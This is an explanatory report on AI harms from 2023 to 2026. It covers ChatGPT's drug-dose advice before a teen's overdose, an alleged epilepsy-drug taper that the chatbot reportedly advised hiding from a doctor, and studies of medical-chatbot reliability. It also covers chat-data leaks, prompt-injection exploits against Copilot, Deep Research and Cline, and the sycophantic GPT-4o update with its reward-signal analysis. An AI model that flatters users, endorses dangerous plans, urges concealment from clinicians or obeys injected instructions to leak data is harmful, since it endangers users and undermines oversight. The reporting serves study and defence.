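Sam Nelson, a psychology student from California, died of an overdose at 19. Unlike the bromide case, this one has a chat log. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave journalists 18 months of his chats, and SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) quotes them at length.

In November 2023 Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom would get him high. Kratom is a plant-based drug, sold openly in much of the United States, that can slow breathing. He said he did not want to overdose and could find little information online. ChatGPT refused to discuss it and told him to see a health professional. He replied that he hoped he would not overdose, and closed the tab.

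ChatGPT's answers changed as he kept asking about drugs. In February 2025 he asked whether he could safely combine cannabis with a high dose of Xanax, a prescription drug for anxiety. ChatGPT said no. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it suggested a type of cannabis and an upper limit for the Xanax. On another occasion it helped him plan how much cough syrup to take to hallucinate, and made him a playlist. Nine or ten hours into this conversation, he said he might take twice as much next time. ChatGPT praised his "harm reduction instincts" and told him, "You're doing this right."

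By this stage ChatGPT was agreeing with a plan that Nelson had already made. Its early refusals had addressed whether he should take a drug at all, but its later answers treated that as settled and helped with the details. He encouraged this change by presenting questions as theoretical or ordering ChatGPT not to dodge them. Its memory of his earlier chats, which was full by the time he died, may have had the same effect. OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation gets longer.

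Two weeks before Nelson's death, a friend typing on his account told ChatGPT that Nelson had taken an enormous quantity of Xanax. ChatGPT correctly called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. But over the next ten hours it also gave advice on reducing his tolerance to the drug. Nelson then seems to have mixed Xanax with kratom. He asked whether this could blur his vision and said he did not want to hear about the dangers. ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs could be depressing his nervous system, but told him the blurring was probably temporary. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers.

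Shortly after midnight on 31 May 2025, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether a little Xanax would relieve his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not had other depressants, such as alcohol. It then suggested a dose to take if the symptoms felt intense. His mother found him that afternoon. The toxicology report attributed his death to alcohol, Xanax and kratom, and put his blood alcohol at more than one and a half times the usual American limit for driving.

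Nelson therefore died after doing something ChatGPT had told him not to do. But the warning about alcohol was a condition he was supposed to check himself, late at night and while on drugs. A pharmacist would have asked whether he had been drinking. Smolin went further and said he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to someone using kratom.

Turner-Scott and her husband sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that the company deliberately removed safety measures to keep users engaged (PPC Land, 2026). The family's lawyers claim in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". ChatGPT did call the mix dangerous in the log, which weakens this claim, but a warning followed by a dose can leave the impression that somebody has taken the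 danger into account. No court has ruled on what caused the death.

OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, it said Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that it has since updated and withdrawn, and that the chatbot is no substitute for medical care.

OpenAI had measured how well that version handled health questions. GPT-4o scored 32% on realistic conversations and 0% on a harder set in the company's own test, which awards points for what a good answer should contain. Answers lose points for omitting useful information as well as for dangerous advice, so the 32% score does not show what share of them were dangerous. OpenAI published the 32% figure in May 2025, less than three weeks before Nelson died. By then, GPT-4o had been answering the public's health questions for a year.

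Returning to the flat refusals of 2023 might not be safer. Nelson asked his first question partly to avoid an overdose, and the refusal gave him nothing he could use. Public-health workers who practise harm reduction give accurate warnings to people who will take drugs anyway. A chatbot could do the same while refusing to suggest doses or combinations. There is little evidence on where people turn after a chatbot refuses them, or whether they end up safer.

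### Bowen Wan, February 2026

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old in Seattle, was taking lamotrigine for severe epilepsy. She had moved to the United States from a village in China, and Amazon had told her it was eliminating her job. She was lonely and in 2025 sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

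Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) summarises the complaint. Wan worried that lamotrigine was affecting her speech, and she wanted to be more fluent in job interviews. The parents allege that on 16 January GPT-4o began guiding her through a plan to cut her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days.

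According to the complaint, ChatGPT advised Wan before her doctor's appointment on 29 January not to mention the taper. She also declined a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level, and the chatbot allegedly praised her for it. If this is accurate, it is the most serious allegation in the case, because the doctor and the blood test were most likely to have revealed what she was doing.

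She died on or about 12 February. The complaint says the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, in which a person with epilepsy dies with no other evident cause. It also says her lamotrigine level after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's range.

The drug's American label warns that stopping abruptly may bring on more seizures, and calls for reducing the dose in steps over at least two weeks. The taper was planned to last 25 days, which weakens the case against ChatGPT based on the taper's speed. But the label's schedule is for patients who have a good reason to stop the drug. It does not justify stopping for the sake of job interviews when a patient has severe epilepsy, no doctor watching for seizures and perhaps no replacement drug. Doctors told the New York Times that the taper was unsafe and could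 trigger seizures.

The low drug level fits the parents' account that their daughter had almost stopped taking lamotrigine. It does not prove the taper killed her, because people who take their medicine as prescribed also die suddenly of epilepsy. No court has tested whether ChatGPT devised the plan, whether it told her to hide it, or whether the taper contributed to her death. The parents also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports.

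OpenAI's spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after she died, so it was still offering the model while she was reducing her dose. Nine months earlier, it had published GPT-4o's low score on health conversations, and it had already released models that scored much better.

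### Good models, poor results

Individual cases cannot show how well chatbots generally advise the public. The most careful experiment on this question is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms, and agreed on which conditions might explain them and how urgently the person needed care. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants had to name a relevant condition and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

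| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. Many left out important details when describing symptoms. The chatbots' replies often included a relevant condition alongside wrong ones, and participants could not tell which to believe. Small differences in wording also mattered. When two people described much the same signs of bleeding around the brain, one reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

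The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients got better results than the real people had, and their results predicted poorly how real people would do. This is a problem for developers who test their chatbots on simulated users. Simulated patients tend to describe their symptoms clearly and in full, which frightened or inexperienced people often fail to do.

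The participants were healthy volunteers acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models are also old, and newer ones may ask users more questions. The study does not show how much that would help.

The model itself can also be at fault, as a test of ChatGPT Health found. OpenAI introduced this part of ChatGPT, which is devoted to medical questions, in January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, varying details such as the patient's race and sex to obtain 960 answers. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* that February. In 52% of its answers to emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day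 or two. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health received a complete description of each case, so these errors didn't come from users describing their symptoms badly. The researchers chose cases to cover a wide range of urgency, which made emergencies a much larger share of the test than of the questions people really ask. The 52% error rate applies only to the emergencies in the test, not to health answers as a whole.

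### Evidence of benefit

Models have improved at answering health questions. In August 2025 a newer OpenAI model scored a little under 70% on the same realistic conversations where GPT-4o had scored 32%. But OpenAI wrote and graded this test, and given the Oxford results, a better score may not mean that users make better decisions.

The strongest evidence that the technology can help patients comes from a study in which professionals used it. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits. Some of the clinicians had a tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. The tool was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the company had an interest in the result. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than colleagues without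 it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to feel better, so the study did not show that fewer errors led to better health.

Wan's parents blame GPT-4o for the taper. In Nairobi, a clinician had examined the patient before the notes went to the model, and could reject its suggestions. A patient at home has neither protection, though a chatbot can still lead them to a clinician who provides both. On a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog, a hospital doctor describes a patient who arrived with a chatbot's dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The recommendation lacked the clinical context needed to interpret the result, but the chatbot had also prompted the patient to look at the result and raise the concern with the doctor. The doctor thought this had made the patient more involved in their own care.

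## 2023 to 2026: security flaws found in chatbots after release

Anyone who asks a chatbot about a medicine, a marriage or a job leaves a written record on a company's servers. That record can leak through an ordinary programming error, a feature that makes it too easy to publish a conversation, or prompt injection, which affects only software built on language models. This section covers flaws in chatbots themselves, not in software that chatbots write or inspect. Most of these flaws exposed private information, or could have exposed it, with no known injury.

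### Other people's chats, March 2023

On Monday 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their chat history. OpenAI took the service offline that morning after users reported the problem, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT's March 20 Outage*. In a report later that week, OpenAI disclosed that payment details had also leaked.

For nine hours before the shutdown, a subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, could have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and card type, expiry date and last four digits. Full card numbers never appeared. The bug may have exposed the details of 1.2% of the subscribers who were active in those hours, but OpenAI did not say how many people that was. It thought strangers had seen the details of very few of them, because a stranger would have had to open a particular account page or a misdirected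 confirmation email. It also said some details might have leaked before 20 March, though it had not confirmed any such case.

The fault lay in redis-py, open-source software that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch users' details from a fast temporary store. Many users' requests shared the same connections, and the software matched answers to requests only by their order. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the queue and went to the next user's request. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and produced an error message, but occasionally the type was right and ChatGPT showed the data to the second user as their own. The bug did serious damage only after 1 a.m. that Monday, when a change OpenAI made to its server accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests.

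OpenAI sent the software's maintainers a patch, searched its logs to identify the people affected and notified them. It also added a check that data from the temporary store belongs to the user who asked for it. The company's report mentions no fraud resulting from the leak.

The language model played no part in this, so test sets and red-teaming, which examine what a model writes, would not have found the bug. The same bug could have occurred in an online shop, but people tell chatbots things they would not tell a shop, and even the title of a conversation can reveal an illness or a divorce.

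### Shared conversations on Google, 2025

In the summer of 2025, a ChatGPT feature exposed users' conversations while working as designed. Users could already share a conversation by link, and OpenAI added a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable" that allowed Google, Bing and other search engines to list the conversation (Constantinescu, 2025, *OpenAI Pulls 'Make Chat Discoverable' Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy*). According to press coverage quoted in a mailing-list post, *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (David, 2025), the warning about search engines appeared below the checkbox in smaller, lighter text.

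Fast Company journalists searched Google and found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, according to The Washington Times (2025). They included assessments of job applicants, accounts of mental health problems, confessions of crimes and companies' private code, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*. The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search* reported that none of the results publicly identified the user. However, a colleague or relative may easily recognise someone who describes their job, town and family.

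The figure of 4,500 is the number of conversations found in one search, so it does not show how many people were exposed. One person may have shared several conversations, and other search engines may have listed more. Some users presumably wanted strangers to read what they had shared. Nobody knows how many ticked the box by mistake or thought "discoverable" meant that only a friend with the link could find the conversation. They had some reason to think so, because OpenAI's website appears to have said at one point that shared links were not designed to show up in public search results, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*.

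OpenAI at first defended the label as "sufficiently clear". On 31 July its security chief, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option, which he called a "short-lived experiment", because it had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". He didn't say in the announcement when the feature had launched, and Search Engine Land noted that it had rolled out quietly. OpenAI also began asking search engines to drop the pages, but this takes time and doesn't remove copies that people have already saved.

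If OpenAI had run a trial with a few dozen ordinary users and then asked them who could now read their conversation, it might well have discovered the confusion. There is no public evidence that it ran such a trial. Three weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google was also listing conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Besides exposing users' conversations, the transcripts showed that Grok had told one user how to make an illegal drug.

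### Why models mistake text for instructions

OpenAI could correct a faulty queue and remove a checkbox, but prompt injection is much harder to fix because it comes from the way language models work.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how prompt injection arises with a hypothetical example. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The software joins the developer's system prompt, the recruiter's request and the CV into one long text. The model has no separate channel for instructions, so nothing in its design stops it from treating the applicant's line as an instruction.

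Databases once had a similar weakness, known as SQL injection. An attacker could type a command into a box on a web page, such as the one for a surname, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it could never run the text as a command. David C argues that nobody can do the same for a language model, because inside the model there is only text. He thinks it is quite possible that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection.

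Developers can still make prompt injection less likely to succeed. They can train a model to prioritize the developer's instructions over anything in a document, mark outside text as untrusted, or use a filter to catch suspicious passages before they reach the model. If a filter blocks only known phrases, an attacker can reword the request, write it in another language, encode it or hide it in an image. A filter that blocks everything resembling an instruction will also block many normal emails, because colleagues often ask one another to do things. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that training now stops nearly all the attacks the company tried, but attackers can make repeated attempts.

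*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe in detail how an outsider could carry out prompt injection without using the chatbot. Early work had assumed that the attacker would be the person typing to it. The paper showed that the attack worked on Microsoft's newly released Bing chatbot. When a user had the chatbot open beside a web page in Microsoft's browser, hidden text on the page could change the chatbot's behaviour.

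Greshake and colleagues also predicted attacks on assistants with access to a user's email, which barely existed at the time. Such an assistant might receive instructions in a message, then collect personal data and send it out without the user's involvement. The instructions might also spread from one person's assistant to another's, like a computer worm. They listed Microsoft 365 Copilot among the new products of this kind and criticized companies for adding models to their software without adequate safety evaluations.

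### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, can search a worker's emails, files and chats to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could get at this information by sending the worker an email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the worker didn't have to click on anything. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that it was the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

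EchoLeak combined three abilities of Copilot that are harmless separately: reading private company data, reading messages from strangers, and sending information outside the company. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and noted that researchers had already found similar leaks in a dozen other products (Willison, 2025). Copilot's access controls did not help much, because they only stopped workers from reaching files they weren't entitled to see, and Copilot was acting for a worker who was entitled to see the files.

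Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which took five months to fix it. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was very slow for the industry. He said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then discovered further security issues in May. Aim waited until the work was complete and published its findings on 11 June. Customers didn't need to install anything, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

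Neither company told Goldman how many people were exposed. In principle, until Microsoft fixed the flaw, it could have affected any organisation that used Copilot and received email from outside. The date the exposure began is unknown. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Such ratings measure what an attacker could do with a flaw and are not evidence that anyone has exploited it.

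Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication, according to a copy of the official record at GCVE (2025). This is fairly good evidence, since Microsoft runs the service and can examine its logs, but it isn't conclusive. Gruss said Copilot could hide where its instructions had come from, so a victim might not have noticed anything. Aim has a commercial interest because it sells protection for AI systems, and Gruss's remark that he would be "terrified" to run a company adopting AI agents also helps promote its products.

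Microsoft had said that it did not foresee Bing's long conversations, but it had reason to expect an attack like EchoLeak. Greshake and colleagues had described one two years earlier, and Microsoft had fixed a closely related flaw in July 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how that flaw let a phishing email make Copilot gather sensitive information from the user's inbox and place it invisibly in a link, which the user still had to click. Gruss acknowledged that Microsoft had put defences against such attacks at several points in Copilot. The company therefore seems to have known about the risk and released a product whose defences turned out to be inadequate, although by David C's argument nobody could have supplied complete ones.

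### The same weakness in 2026

By 2026 Copilot could do more, and researchers kept finding ways to make it leak data. The security company Varonis found SearchLeak, which combined prompt injection with ordinary web bugs and could let an attacker access emails, calendar entries and login codes (Underhill, 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Two months later Varonis published CoSnitch, which also tampered with the assistant's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

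On 3 December the researchers who discovered EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click flaws under the name ReLeak. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak.

| Flaw in Copilot | What the victim had to do | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 email flaw | Click on a link | Found in February 2024, fixed in July |
| EchoLeak | Nothing | Found in January 2025, fixed by June |
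| SearchLeak | Click once | Made public in June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Open a malicious link | Made public in August 2026, after a fix |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Ask Copilot an ordinary work question | Reported in July and August 2026, fixed between September and November |

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how data got out through each of the three ReLeak flaws. One used Copilot's ability to display images, another its ability to create documents, and the third its ability to run short programs. Microsoft had meant to cut those programs off from the internet, but the researchers got around the restriction. Microsoft's defences against prompt injection did not stop any of the attacks. Cato knows of no customer who lost data, and Microsoft has fixed all three flaws on its servers.

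Each fix blocked one way of getting data out of Copilot, but a year and a half after EchoLeak, Copilot still treated text from strangers as instructions. This is why Cato's researchers complained of too little progress. The table could also be read in Microsoft's favour, since outsiders found and reported the flaws, the company fixed them, and there are no known victims. However, the table can include only reported flaws, and a criminal who found one would have had good reason to keep it secret.

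In June 2025 researchers reported a problem similar to Copilot's in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. Hidden text in an email could make Deep Research send private information from the inbox to an attacker. The request was sent from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer's security software might never have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and the account in *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions no victims.

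Assistants that act for users also make ordinary bugs more dangerous. In July 2026 the security firm Manifold showed that other add-ons in a person's browser could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and have it read the person's mail, documents and calendar. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the assistant did not verify that commands came from the user. A similar missing check was behind the leak of March 2023, and the attack needed no prompt injection. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking first. In that mode, the assistant could read everything without showing the user a permission request.

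### Cline, February 2026

The best-documented successful intrusion involves Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, Cline began using Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine where it read the reports. Cline admits in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on that machine.

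The machine had few permissions of its own, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published new versions of Cline's software. An attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing passwords. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported this privately on 1 January, and Cline did nothing for 39 days. When Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, the company removed the vulnerable system within half an hour and started replacing its passwords, but it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. Nobody realised, because a management page showed no active passwords of that type.

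Eight days later, somebody used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a legitimate program they had not asked for. Cline compared the release with the previous one and found no other change. It also checked every version published since December and found no others that were unauthorised. It said no user data had been taken and called the impact low.

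Cline admitted most of this against its own interest. Its statement that the impact was low favours the company, but the file comparison supports it. The intruder's identity and exact route are less certain. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry says that an unknown person "reportedly" exploited the prompt injection flaw to obtain the password. With the same access, an intruder could have sent users a program that stole their files.

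Prompt injection was the first of several failures. Cline could have prevented the release by reading Khan's report or by deleting the right password. It could also have avoided the risk in December by withholding the power to run commands, which sorting bug reports does not require. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents.

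Cline has since removed the sorting system and said that any future one will be able to read but not run commands. David C recommends a similar approach. He thinks developers should assume that an attacker will sometimes manage to confuse the model, and should use ordinary software, which an attacker's wording cannot override, to limit what the model can do. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista, that a model reading something from an outsider should have no more power than the developer would give that outsider. An email assistant that followed this rule could still summarise a stranger's message, but it could not search the company's files or send anything out while doing so. It would also be less useful, because people buy these assistants largely to connect incoming messages with everything else they have on file.

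## April 2025: the GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The model had learned this behaviour in training, not from an attacker or a software bug. OpenAI first explained what had happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a much fuller report on 2 May. Its staff later told journalists more about how the company came to release the model despite some of its testers' doubts.

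### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman wrote on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

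Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying replies. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth "so clearly and powerfully". Another user wrote that after an hour's conversation ChatGPT was insisting they were a messenger from God.

Posts like these cannot show how often ChatGPT gave such replies, and some users were probably trying to provoke them. OpenAI's admission is better evidence. The company wrote that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

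OpenAI monitored the update for two days and by Sunday had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was much faster than replacing the model, as a stopgap until it could restore an older one. It replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison (2025) published both versions. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The phrase had looked like the explanation, especially because Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, had said that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects".

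OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid destabilising the service. Free users had the older version back by Tuesday morning, and Altman said paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced" behaviour, but it had a milder form of the same fault. Inside the company, the withdrawn update was called HH and the restored one, from late March, was called GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. During that spring and summer, some users had long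 delusional conversations with ChatGPT, a few of which ended in death.

### How approval outweighed honesty

Each update to GPT-4o combined many small training changes that OpenAI had tested separately. This one included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

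The change OpenAI described most fully was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may click it when an answer is right or when it pleases them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

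This can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share *w* of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.4*w* overall and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The flattering answer therefore scores higher once approval has more than 37.5% of the total weight. If the primary signal has a weight of 1, the two answers tie when the developer adds an approval signal with a weight of 0.6.

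How much the model's answers change depends on how hard the developer trains it towards high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training. The table applies this formula to the invented example, for a model that gave the flattering answer 20% of the time before training.

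| Weight on approval | Honest answer's score | Flattering answer's score | Flattery after gentle training (*β* = 10) | Flattery after hard training (*β* = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 40% | 83% |

In the last row, the flattering answer leads by only 0.10, but hard training makes it the usual reply. A fairly small change in the weights can therefore produce a large change in behaviour. Whether the same training removes flattery or spreads it depends on how the weights are set.

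OpenAI has not published the real weights of its reward signals, and its two reports differ slightly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It described the feedback in the first report as something it uses to teach its models, but in the second as a signal added in this update. Earlier models may have learned from the feedback less directly. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used it as a reward before, since the company had been collecting it for a couple of years.

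Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' clicks and then used its predictions as rewards. If so, GPT-4o was trained on predictions of what users would like, and could have learned to exploit the errors in those predictions. This is an outsider's guess, though an informed one, since Lambert writes regularly about these training methods.

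### What research says about the cause

Researchers had already suggested that human ratings might teach a model to flatter. The main study, Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), appeared 18 months before the update.

The researchers first tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to have written it or said they liked it. When a user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

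Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a statistical model to find which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful answers.

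Another experiment used 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A preference model scores answers in place of a human rater. This one scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

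Earlier stages of training probably contributed to sycophancy alongside human ratings, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Some kinds of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning, but using the same preference model to select answers reduced other kinds.

Shapira and colleagues help to explain the mixed results. In their analysis, training increases agreement with a false belief only where agreeing answers tend to earn higher rewards than corrections. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more replies,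 the selected ones became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had earned the higher reward, and less sycophantic on the rest, so an average over all questions can hide both changes.

As a remedy, they also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the last row of the table, a penalty of 0.10 would keep flattery at 20%. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. However, they did not train a model with the penalty, and using it requires a program that can reliably detect when an answer endorses a false belief, which is difficult when only the tone conveys the endorsement.

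*Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a predictable result of RLHF when raters favour agreement. A model that learns only whether people preferred an answer cannot represent honesty and agreement separately. The argument seems to apply especially well to thumbs-up clicks, which record that a user approved but not why.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) challenge this explanation most directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so a study has to check whether the agreement was warranted. They examined three collections of human ratings, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often widest where agreement was appropriate.

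This weakens the simple story that people generally reward flattery, but it leaves room for a narrower version that fits the GPT-4o case rather well. On moral and personal claims that were wrong, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer depended heavily on who was rating:

| Who rated the answers | Margin for the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|
| Real users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models | +23.4 points |
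| Crowdworkers told to judge as if they had written the request | +3.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries, in a project on differing values | −2.3 points |

The collections differ in other ways, so the table does not prove that people are worse judges of answers to their own questions. But Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who wrote that sycophancy "probably results" when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture that someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. Ratings from the thumbs buttons always come from the person who asked the question.

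A developer can also introduce sycophancy without using clicks. Companies increasingly have a language model grade answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write criteria for 20 desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, the researchers trained one small model on its criteria and another on criteria for the opposite quality. Unwarranted agreement was about 3 percentage points more common in the models trained on the desirable qualities (39.9% against 36.9%). The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The researchers had picked qualities likely to show the effect, and 20 chosen at random gave mixed results. Still, OpenAI had meant ChatGPT's default personality to be supportive, and acknowledged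 in its first report that such qualities can have unintended side effects.

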